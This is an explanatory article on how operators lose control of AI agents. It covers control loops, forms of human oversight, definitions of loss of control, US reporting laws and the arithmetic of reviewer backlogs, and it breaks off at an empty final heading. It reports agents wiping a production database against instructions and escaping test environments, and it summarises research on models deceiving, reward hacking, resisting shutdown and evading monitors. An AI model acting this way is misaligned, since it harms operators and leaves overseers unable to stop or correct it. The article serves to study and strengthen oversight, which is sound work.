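# Loss of control over AI agents that act in the world

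## What it takes to be in control of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. The operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent, writes its instructions and decides which tools and accounts it may use. The agent may then work for hours without further human input. Loss of control means that people can no longer prevent, stop or correct what the agent does, though definitions differ on how severe and lasting this must be. Much of the debate concerns a future system that outwits its makers and works against them, but operators can also lose control of the agents they already run in more ordinary ways.

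### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. A program turns some of the model's output into actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt containing the instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle of observing, choosing an action and acting repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

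An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Unless a permission rule stops it partway, the user has no further say until the turn ends.

The model's context window limits how much text it can take in and produce in one call, and the operator's instructions share that window with the record of everything the agent has done since it started. When the text grows past a set length, Codex performs context compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter one, and continues from there. The agent's policy, meaning what it does in each situation, therefore depends on more than its instructions and can differ from what they say to do.

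In a hypothetical company, an AI purchasing agent restocks the warehouse by reading stock levels, comparing suppliers' prices, writing orders and paying for them. It takes 600 actions an hour, of which six (1%) are irreversible payments, meaning that the company cannot get the money back, or only at a cost out of proportion to the sum. Two reviewers oversee the agent, and each can examine 30 actions an hour.

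### What control consists of

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) notes that even long discussions of losing control to AI seldom explain what control is. It defines control as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. A person who hopes to win the lottery doesn't control whether they win, because no honest method wins reliably.

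Unlike most others, this definition centres on the operator's goals rather than on the agent. A company that can switch off its purchasing agent at any moment, but has no other way to keep the warehouse stocked, controls the agent but has lost control of its purchasing. An operator can also achieve a goal without direct control, as a shepherd with a dog moves the flock where it should go without directing each sheep. Chin and colleagues do not specify what counts as "plausible" or "reliable" and leave both to whoever sets the goal. An operator therefore has to decide, for example, how many wrong payments a month are too many before applying the definition.

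Control in this sense has four requirements. The operator must be able to set and reset goals. There must be a working control loop. The system must have requisite variety, which roughly means enough capacity to counter whatever goes wrong. If parts of the system pursue their own goals, those goals must fit the goals of the whole.

Resetting goals deserves as much attention as setting them. Chin and colleagues give the example of a tourist who meets a traffic jam on the way to the airport. The tourist can change the route, take a later flight or call off the trip, and each choice gives up a small goal to save a larger one. A tourist who insists on the original route misses the flight and loses the holiday. An operator resets an agent's goals by giving it a new instruction, which has to reach the agent and change what it does, even halfway through a task.

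The control loop is the cycle of observing what a system does, deciding what to change, and changing it. The agent's own loop has the same shape, and the two are easy to confuse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the agent's loop as an inner loop that does the task, and places it inside an outer loop in which overseers monitor the inner one, weigh the risks, and then intervene or decide to leave it alone. The inner loop can run smoothly while nobody is running the outer one. Overseers also need to understand what they are monitoring. A theorem by the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby holds that a good regulator must have a model of the thing it regulates. For example, a reviewer who does not know why the company buys from a certain supplier can hardly judge an order placed with a different one.

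The parts of a system can have different goals from the whole, but those goals have to be compatible where the parts interact. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that pays drivers a bonus for parcels delivered, but counts a parcel as delivered once the driver scans its barcode at the address. A driver can scan the code, keep the parcel and collect the bonus. An operator who judges a purchasing agent by the number of orders it completes makes the same mistake.

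### Why timing is part of capacity

The law of requisite variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation in machines, living things and organisations. Variety is the number of distinct states a thing can be in, or of distinct responses it can give. Under Ashby's law, a regulator can keep a system within bounds only if its responses are at least as varied as the disturbances it has to absorb. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives the condition for complete control as V(R) ≥ V(E), where V(R) is the variety of the regulator and V(E) is the variety of the environment. For example, a thermostat that can only turn a heater on and off cannot keep a room cool in a heatwave.

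Complete control in this sense is impossible, because no real system can counter every possible disturbance. The law still helps identify disturbances that an operator has no way to counter. But it is easy to read the law too narrowly, as being only about strength or having enough options.

Chin and colleagues point out that a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is unlikely to keep an office within 2°C of 20°C. In an invented example, the office cools by half a degree an hour when the heating is off, so it falls from 20°C to the lower limit in four hours. The thermostat has to take a reading and start the heater well within that time, but with one reading a year, the gap between readings is 8,760 hours. The room would be cold for most of the winter even if the sensor were exact and the heater powerful and working.

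How often a thermostat must read the temperature depends on the room as much as on the device, and a draughtier room needs more frequent readings. Similarly, an operator who moves to a faster model, or gives an agent more tools, needs to check the agent more often if the means of oversight stay the same.

*The CASE Framework* (2026) cites a version of this argument against audits, which is that occasional checks alone cannot match the variety of a fleet of agents that choose their own paths. If the purchasing agent runs day and night, it will have taken 100,800 actions and made 1,008 irreversible payments by the time of a weekly audit. The auditors may understand every one of them, but they check too rarely to control the agent.

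Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will actually do, its effective variety. Only effective variety counts towards control. A heater that could warm the room in a blizzard does not help if someone has capped its power to save fuel. There is a similar gap between what human overseers are entitled to do and what they actually do.

### Before, during or after the action

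People can oversee an agent by approving each action before it happens, by watching the agent and interrupting it, or by reviewing its work afterwards. The phrase "human in the loop" is often used without distinguishing these. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to separate traditions: in aviation the human prevents accidents, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises grave decisions, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback for training. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that information, delay and workload depend on where the human is in the process, so the mere presence of a human does very little to establish that the agent is under control.

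Approving each action requires an approval gate, a point where the action waits for permission. The gate lets a person stop a bad payment before it leaves the account. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws on Baum and Laux's distinction between being *in* the loop and *on* the loop. Someone in the loop is part of the process, because it can't produce any output without their approval. Someone on the loop stands outside the process and can prevent, change or override its output. Baum and Laux count only the outside position as oversight in the full sense. The distinction matters because a person who has to click before anything can happen is under pressure to keep things moving.

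An approval gate slows an agent down. If every action of the purchasing agent had to wait for approval, it would slow to 60 actions an hour, and the two reviewers would need ten hours to clear what it normally does in one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at points chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. For the purchasing agent, the obvious choice is a gate on payments alone, because two people can easily examine six payments an hour.

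People asked to approve an agent's actions may not examine them properly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. An experiment provides stronger evidence. Of 1,053 paid testers who each met one plainly dangerous command during a coding session, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

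Developers at work may well do better than 13.6%, since the testers were not guarding their own projects and Anthropic was making the case for that automatic check. The fall over the course of a session is harder to explain away. All the testers could refuse, but few did, which is the gap between intrinsic and effective variety. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so people seem able to scrutinise an agent when they are deciding on more than a single command.

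With experience, users tend to move from approving an agent's actions to watching it work. According to The Decoder's report on a February 2026 study by Anthropic, new Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with some 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users. Automatic checks encourage the same shift towards watching. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with these checks than under the previous default. Watching suits work that is slow enough for someone to step in, but not actions like a payment that goes through in a second.

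Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards takes the least of people's time, because the reviewer need not be present when the agent acts. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* describes a study in which tutors read records of students' conversations with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. The paper predicts that this kind of oversight will spread, since it scales better as systems become more autonomous. Such review can improve later answers and sometimes correct one already given, but it comes too late to prevent an irreversible action. So does asking the user after the agent has acted, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes as notification rather than control.

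### How the loop fails

Speed, policy drift and concept drift each break the operator's control loop at a different step, and none of them requires an agent that wants to escape. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that systems far below superintelligence can cause the loss. In the cases below, the purchasing agent uses only the tools the operator gave it, hides nothing, and would stop at once if someone told it to.

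Intervention can fail when an agent acts faster than people can review its actions. Suppose that the agent misreads a supplier's new price list and starts to order by the crate instead of by the piece. It takes an action every six seconds, while a reviewer needs two minutes to examine one of these orders. The reviewer may see the mistake, correctly decide to stop the agent, and find that the stop works. But in those two minutes the agent has taken 20 more actions, one of which may have been another irreversible payment. Chin and colleagues compare this kind of failure to a truck driver who knows when to brake but brakes a little too late. The volume of actions makes the problem worse, because the two reviewers can examine only 60 of the 600 actions the agent takes in an hour.

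Policy drift, the gradual movement of an agent's behaviour away from its instructions, breaks the observing step of the control loop. Suppose the instructions call for three quotes before every order. After some weeks the agent gathers only two quotes for small orders, then one, and eventually it does the same for large orders. A reviewer who opens any single order sees a known supplier and a reasonable price, and approves it. Because reviewers check orders one at a time, they miss the pattern and don't see an error to correct. To notice it, they would need a baseline, a record of the agent's earlier behaviour to compare with its current behaviour. Sometimes the agent's goal also shifts, which is called goal drift. For example, the agent begins by seeking the lowest cost and ends by seeking the shortest queue of open orders. Its goal then no longer fits the company's, so control fails on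 that requirement as well as on observing.

Under concept drift, the agent stays the same but the world changes, so a rule that used to be right becomes wrong. This breaks the step of deciding. Suppose the company has told the agent to pay one supplier in advance in return for a discount, which is sensible while the supplier is financially sound. When the supplier slides towards bankruptcy, the agent keeps paying in advance, as instructed, for goods that will never arrive. Late deliveries may even show up in the stock figures, but the rule doesn't take them into account. Chin and colleagues call this rigidity, and their example is a driver who keeps to the legal speed limit on an icy road. The remedy is to reset the goal, but somebody has to notice that it needs resetting. They have to look at the supplier to find the fault, because the agent still matches its baseline and behaves just as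 it did on the day the company approved the rule.

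## Deciding whether a failure counts as loss of control

An AI purchasing agent might pay a failing supplier in advance, and the company could stop such payments with one new instruction. Most definitions of loss of control would not cover this case, but a few would. The choice of definition can determine whether a developer has to report an incident to the authorities, and whether anyone treats a small failure as a warning of a larger one.

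### What the definitions require

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, uses one of the narrower definitions. It reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research pointed out that this left open whether a very difficult but successful recovery would count. Under the 2026 wording, such a case counts. The Singapore Consensus of July 2026 still uses the older phrase, so it has the same ambiguity.

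The two documents also differ in which routes to loss of control they cover. In active loss of control, the system works against oversight, for instance by disabling a monitor or giving false accounts of what it did. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising effective oversight, perhaps because they trust the system or because its decisions have become too complex to check. Two reviewers who approve every order without checking it are beginning to lose control this way, even if their agent is obedient. The chapter by Bengio and colleagues covers only the active kind. The Singapore Consensus covers both, and adds that people might deliberately release highly autonomous agents.

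The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which guides developers under the EU's AI Act, sets a lower threshold. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, change or switch off a model, and it sets no minimum duration. On a literal reading, this includes an agent that ignores an instruction once. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant that. The Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. One company's loss of data would be unlikely to meet either condition.

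In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, define loss of control as a state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. They later give a second definition, in which the operator can no longer return the system itself to an earlier safe state. A failure can meet the first definition but not the second. For example, if an agent destroys records that have no backup, the operator can't revert the outcome but can easily reset the agent.

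All these definitions concern what people are able to do. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, a paper from a laboratory at the Chinese technology company Tencent, look at what the agent did. Let A(s) be the set of actions the operator has authorised when the environment is in state s, and let Δ(s, a) be the change that action a makes to the world outside the agent. A run counts as loss of control if, at some step:

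- the agent takes an action a that is not in A(s);
- the change Δ(s, a) is not empty;
- no safeguard interrupts that change.

An agent that considers a forbidden payment, or attempts one that a filter blocks, does not meet the test. An auditor can apply the test from records without guessing the agent's intentions. Ying and colleagues used it to score 1,800 simulated runs automatically. However, the test does not account for the size of the harm or whether it is reversed. A forbidden payment of one dollar that the bank refunds within a minute counts as much as one that ruins the company.

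A bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines loss of control even more broadly. Its scenarios, which Stix and colleagues quote, include any in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, departs from its operators' rules or works beyond its intended scope. The bill mentions harm to humanity only in the last scenario, on unpredictable behaviour, so many ordinary malfunctions would qualify.

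Definitions also differ on whose control matters. Bengio and colleagues require a system to be outside *anyone's* control, so an agent that a thief has hijacked doesn't count, because the thief controls it. The company that deployed the agent would disagree, and the institute's definition, which refers to the human operator, fits the company's view better. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) say that control fails when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system.

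### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues treat loss of control as a matter of degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, and kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate the economic damage. They then placed each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both keeping the AI system from doing more and halting whatever it has already set going. Interrupting the harm does not include repairing damage already done.

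They distinguish three degrees. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and affects humanity as a whole, as extinction would. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict, and none was a deviation. Stix and colleagues conclude that deviations should not count as loss of control at all. (Uuk and colleagues summarise the bounded degree as high severity with low persistence, which leaves out the difficulty of containing it.)

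The line between a deviation and bounded loss of control lies at $1.4 billion of economic damage. It comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which set the threshold for a cyberattack on data at $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. On their logarithmic scale, damage of D dollars scores

100 × log₁₀(D) / log₁₀(550 trillion).

A loss of $10,000 scores 27, a loss of $1.4 billion scores 62, and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. A purchasing agent that bankrupted its company with $50 million of wrong orders would score 52, and the event would still count as a deviation. The threshold suits a government deciding what deserves national attention, but it is of little use to a company assessing its own agent.

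The graph also can't show when a failure is persistent but not severe, such as when an agent wastes small sums for months and nobody manages to stop it. Few scenarios contain enough detail to estimate persistence separately, so Stix and colleagues use the same dollar figure for both axes.

### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

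- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

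The Act does not define loss of control, so in practice what matters is whether somebody was hurt. It does define catastrophic risk, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of certain types, which include a model evading the control of its developer or user.

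New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 with amendments. According to *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026), these brought it closer to California's law. The article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki gives a list of incidents that matches California's, including loss of control that causes death or injury, and the same 24-hour limit for imminent danger.

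The ordinary deadline is much shorter than California's. It is 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. A developer therefore can't wait to report until its investigation is over. The reports go to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services.

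Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats New York's and California's definitions of catastrophic risk as the same, but Wiley's alert quotes an extra condition in the New York text. Under that condition, a model's evasion of control must itself demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". California's text has no such condition in the corresponding place.

Both laws require frontier developers to report incidents. California defines these as people or companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that only runs a purchasing agent on someone else's model has no such duty, so it can comply with both laws without knowing whether its agent is under control. California also lets members of the public report incidents.

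### Questions to ask about an incident

The operator should first establish whether the agent had an unauthorised effect. For the purchasing agent, the bank's and suppliers' records are more reliable evidence than the agent's own account. A wrong payment stopped by an approval gate is worth recording, but it had no effect. The answer also depends on what the operator had authorised. If the company never set a spending limit, nobody can say whether a $90,000 order was more than the agent was allowed to spend.

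Then the operator has to ask whether anyone could stop the agent, how soon, and at what cost. The time runs from the first wrong action, because harm can build up before anyone notices. If the agent makes six irreversible payments an hour, a five-hour fault may affect 30 of them. The cost of stopping the agent includes whatever the company gives up. If the company has no other way to restock the warehouse, its managers may hesitate to use a working off switch. Bengio and colleagues put no figure on "extremely costly", so the operator has to choose one, preferably before an incident.

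The last step is to state who lost control, and over what. The operator may have lost control of the agent, of one outcome, or of the agent's wider task. A developer may still be able to change a model after the company using it has lost any means of correcting it. "We lost control of the AI" is too vague for people to check or act on, unlike a specific finding such as "The finance team could not stop advance payments between 3 and 20 March".

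### Three incidents

These questions give different results for different kinds of failure. Stix and colleagues describe a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database despite instructions not to change anything. In a hypothetical second case, an agent leaves its test environment, as agents did in July 2026, and alters files on another organisation's server before the testers shut it down. In the third, the purchasing agent gradually goes from getting three quotes per order to getting one, and the reviewers miss the change.

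| Definition | Deleted database | Escape from a test | Slow change in payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ying and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, if three quotes were a condition of paying |
| EU Code, read literally | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, first version | If nobody can restore the data | If nobody can restore the files | If the company can't recover the money |
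| Bengio and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Singapore Consensus | No | No | No |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Deviation | Deviation |
| SB 53 (reportable incident) | No | Only if the agent deceived its developer and catastrophic risk rose | No |

For the deleted database, the definitions differ on whether a forbidden action by the agent is enough to count as loss of control, or whether people must also struggle to regain control. Even if the data is never recovered, persistence, as Stix and colleagues define it, is low because the deletion is over and the agent is easy to stop. Under the institute's second version, the operator is also still in control because the operator can return the agent to a safe state.

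Small changes in the facts could change which definitions count the escape as loss of control. If the boundary of the test environment had held, Ying and colleagues would not count the attempt. If the agent had copied itself to servers that the testers could not find, even the narrow definitions might apply. SB 53's exception for tests covers only evaluations *designed to elicit* deception, so a model that deceived its developer during an ordinary test of its hacking skills could still lead to a report if catastrophic risk rose materially.

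The slow change in payments is the hardest of the three cases to classify. Each payment made without three quotes is an unauthorised effect if the company meant the quotes as a limit on the agent's authority, but only poor work if it meant them as advice on good purchasing. The EU Code's wording doesn't settle the matter either, because the company could redirect the agent at any moment but didn't know that it needed to. Passive loss of control begins this way, with people not using their ability to intervene.

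Ying and colleagues' test misses the case of a company that loses money on advance payments to a failing supplier, because the company authorised every payment. Chin and colleagues' definition, which is based on whether the operator can reliably achieve its goals, covers this case.

### How wide the definition should be

Stix and colleagues argue for a narrow definition because a wide one encourages false alarms. If every deleted database counts as loss of control, policymakers may come to dismiss the larger danger as speculation. They also point out that all 12 of their scenarios involved at least $1.4 billion of damage, and infer that writers on the subject do not use the term for smaller events. This second argument is weak because people who write scenarios tend to choose dramatic ones, and 28 of the original 40 scenarios were excluded for lacking the detail needed to estimate damage.

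The case for a wide definition is that if loss of control has to be nearly or wholly irreversible, nobody can be sure the label applies until it is too late for the label to help. Stix and colleagues accept part of this argument. They describe loss of control as a gradual problem, say it may be hard to tell when control was lost, and allow that some deviations may be early signs of something worse. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also expect it to emerge gradually, as systems accumulate influence over many decisions, and warn that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by the time the signs are severe.

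Their proposal is a scale of warning levels, based on the methods that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats:

- At level 0, nobody has observed any sign of loss of control.
- At level 1, signs appear only in research or controlled tests.
- At level 2, isolated incidents occur in real use, or several studies point to the same sign.
- At level 3, incidents follow a consistent pattern across different deployments.
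- At level 4, incidents are widespread, several signs occur together, systems conceal what they do, or measurable harm has occurred.
- At level 5, control mechanisms have broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

The signs include deception, resistance to shutdown and gradual drift in behaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level applies now. A scale like this lets people record a small failure without calling it a catastrophe, which answers much of the worry about false alarms. But its criteria need tightening. The conditions for level 4 are joined by "and/or", so measurable harm alone might be enough. One deleted database would then put the world at level 4, one step below an emergency.

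A company that runs an agent can best use the wide test to decide when to investigate and the narrow test to decide when to raise the alarm. It can log every unauthorised effect, however small, and keep the term "loss of control" for cases in which people could not prevent, stop or correct what the agent did. The log then preserves early warnings that don't meet the narrow test. It will miss harm that the agent causes while following its instructions, so the company also has to compare the results with what it wanted the agent to achieve.

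### How strong the evidence is for the severe kind

Uuk and colleagues reviewed the evidence for active loss of control, in which an AI system seeks power and resists correction. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could make this possible. For each study, three of the reviewers independently judged whether the test measured the intended property, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A study rated "insufficient" on any of these points could support a verdict of "speculative" at most.

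Their overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the direction and quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Six properties received the same verdict:

- agency, meaning the ability to pursue complex goals independently;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal in training and pursues it competently in new situations;
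- persuasion;
- reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in the way a task is scored;
- self-preservation;
- strategic deception, for which the evidence was broadest.

The evidence that systems can replicate themselves was judged "speculative" because the only two studies had conflicting results. Situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was judged "weakly implausible".

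No study scored highly on whether its result would hold in real use. For the most dangerous properties this may never change, since no responsible researcher would release a self-replicating agent to test it. A modest verdict can therefore reflect what researchers can safely test as much as what the systems can do. The choice of studies creates a bias in the other direction, because Uuk and colleagues chose them partly for their influence, and striking positive results attract more attention than null ones.

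The review covers systems available up to mid-2025 and leaves out passive routes, so it offers no evidence either way about reviewers who stop checking or payments that slowly change. It is also out of date, most visibly on situational awareness. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models regularly recognised evaluation prompts as tests. The Singapore Consensus describes a later evaluation in which Claude 4.6 remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo Research could draw no reliable conclusion about the model's alignment. Recognising a test is only part of situational awareness, and Uuk and colleagues' concern that models may simply have memorised their self-knowledge still applies.

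Part of the February report is also out of date. Bengio and colleagues judged that systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. One reason was that agents could not work on their own for long. They could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but failed on longer ones. By December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Another reason was that systems had shown they could keep themselves running only in certain laboratory settings. The Singapore Consensus has since pointed to existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation.

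The Consensus still describes current capabilities as insufficient for loss of control, but it cites the Safety Report for that judgement, so it is not independent evidence. The February argument that has held up better is that an agent would have to combine many abilities over a long period in the real world, while people tried to regain control. Longer tasks and self-funding agents are steps towards that combination but do not demonstrate it.

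Uuk and colleagues rated each property separately and did not model how they work together. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attempts to do so for 13 newer models. It uses 29 tasks to score each model on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplies the three scores. For example, a model that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 gets a combined score of only 0.064, because a good monitor would catch most of what it tried. The paper then runs the models through 400 simulated cases and counts a failure whenever a model completes a harmful objective without the monitor detecting it.

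Across the models, the combined score correlated with the average failure rate at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57. Even 0.84 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Huang and colleagues built each scenario from the same ingredients as the score. The monitor was also an older model, GPT-4.1, which stronger models may fool easily. The comparison between models is still informative, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, yet Gemini 3 Pro failed more often. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each evaded the monitor.

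## Checking whether people can keep up with the agent

An agent that stops as soon as it is told to can still do a lot of damage before anyone tells it. How much depends on how fast the agent acts and how long people take to notice a fault and stop the agent. An operator can estimate these figures before deployment, and can compare how fast the agent acts with how fast its reviewers can check its actions.

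### Counting the actions before a stop

The basic quantity is the number of actions an agent takes between the start of a fault and the moment somebody stops it:

actions before the stop = action rate × (detection delay + response time)

Detection delay is the time from the start of the fault until a person or monitor detects it. Response time is the time from detection until the agent has stopped or someone has corrected it.

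Suppose the purchasing agent starts ordering by the crate instead of by the piece at 9:00. A warehouse manager notices at 13:00, and the company needs another half hour to stop the agent. At 600 actions an hour for 4.5 hours, the agent has by then taken 2,700 actions, including 27 irreversible payments. Many of the actions, such as reading a stock level, will have done no harm. But the two reviewers still have to find the ones that did, which will take 45 hours at 60 actions an hour.

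The formula also shows which improvements would help most. In this example, an instant off switch would prevent 300 actions, while noticing the fault in half an hour instead of four hours would prevent 2,100. Response time includes working out that the agent is the cause and finding someone with the authority to stop it, as well as pressing the switch. Detection delay is harder to estimate because it depends on how often a fault shows up in the things people check.

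The formula assumes a steady pace, but an agent that retries every failed order may speed up during a fault. The formula also counts actions rather than money, so 27 wrong payments count the same whether they total $5,400 at $200 each or more than $1 million at $40,000 each.

### When review falls behind

The purchasing agent adds 600 actions an hour to the review queue, and the two reviewers together clear 60, so the backlog grows by 540 an hour. After an eight-hour day, 4,320 actions are waiting, which would take both reviewers 72 hours, or nine working days, to clear.

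The reviewers also fall steadily further behind the agent. If they review the actions in sequence, by 17:00 they have examined 480 and reached an order from 9:48. An action that the agent takes *t* hours after the start reaches a reviewer 10*t* hours after the start. If a fault begins at noon on the first day, its first bad order comes up for review 27 working hours later. By then the agent will have taken 16,200 more actions, even if it works only when the reviewers do.

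A backlog grows without limit whenever work arrives faster than people can clear it, so working a little harder does not help. To check everything properly, the company would need 20 reviewers. The two it has could keep up by giving each action 12 seconds instead of two minutes, and this could happen without anyone deciding on it.

The two reviewers can check all six irreversible payments each hour. This takes 12 minutes of one reviewer's time, a tenth of the pair's capacity. In the remaining time, they can examine 54 of the other 594 actions, or one in 11. They should pick these at random from the whole hour, because checking only the first 54 would miss a fault that starts 20 minutes in.

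Six an hour is an average, and the actions may come in bunches. If the agent pays 120 invoices in one hour at the end of the month, the reviewers can check 60 in that hour and need about another hour for the rest. The operator should decide before the month ends whether the agent will wait for the reviewers or make the payments unchecked. The plan also relies on someone having correctly separated the irreversible actions from the rest.

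### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how closely people watch the agents they use. The study covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, drawn from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but nearly all of that work is software engineering. The API data covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could examine only individual tool calls and could not link them into sessions. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting it.

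The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The end of a turn is a natural time for a person to look at what the agent has done. At its usual pace, the purchasing agent would take seven or eight actions in 45 seconds and 450 in 45 minutes.

In a sample of nearly a million tool calls on the public API, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is close to the 1% in the purchasing example and suggests that many operators could have people check every irreversible action. However, Claude estimated reversibility from the context of each call, and some of the calls may have been simulations with no real effect.

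People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes are harder to spot. Both figures are upper bounds, because the researchers found that Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. It was nearly always right when it reported no involvement. Anthropic suggests that people are less involved in complex tasks because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and because these tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

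The same study found that experienced Claude Code users approve everything automatically more often but also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns. Anthropic takes this to mean that they still oversee the agent by watching it and stepping in when needed.

That is plausible, but the study also gives other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so new users may have approved each action because they had not changed the settings. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%), so these users were clearly following the work. But nobody knows how many turns needed an interruption, so a rate of 9% could mean that users caught nearly every fault or that they missed most of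 them.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. These stops don't depend on how fast a person can react, but they do require the agent to register some uncertainty, and an agent that has misread a price list may not register any.

Newer figures strengthen the worry that approval becomes a habit. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything, so in practice they allowed nearly every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous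 human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a "sizable minority" of internal users at OpenAI who had allowed every command beginning with "python".

These figures do not refute the February reading, because someone who has switched off the prompts may still be watching. Both accounts may well be true of the same people. They may pay attention to whether the work is going well, which would explain why they interrupt and reject so many of the agent's plans, but pay little attention to whether a particular command is safe. Such a user would soon notice a purchasing agent that had got stuck, but could easily miss one that kept working while paying the wrong supplier.

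Software work is also unusually easy to supervise by watching, because people can test code before releasing it. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

### When one action does the damage

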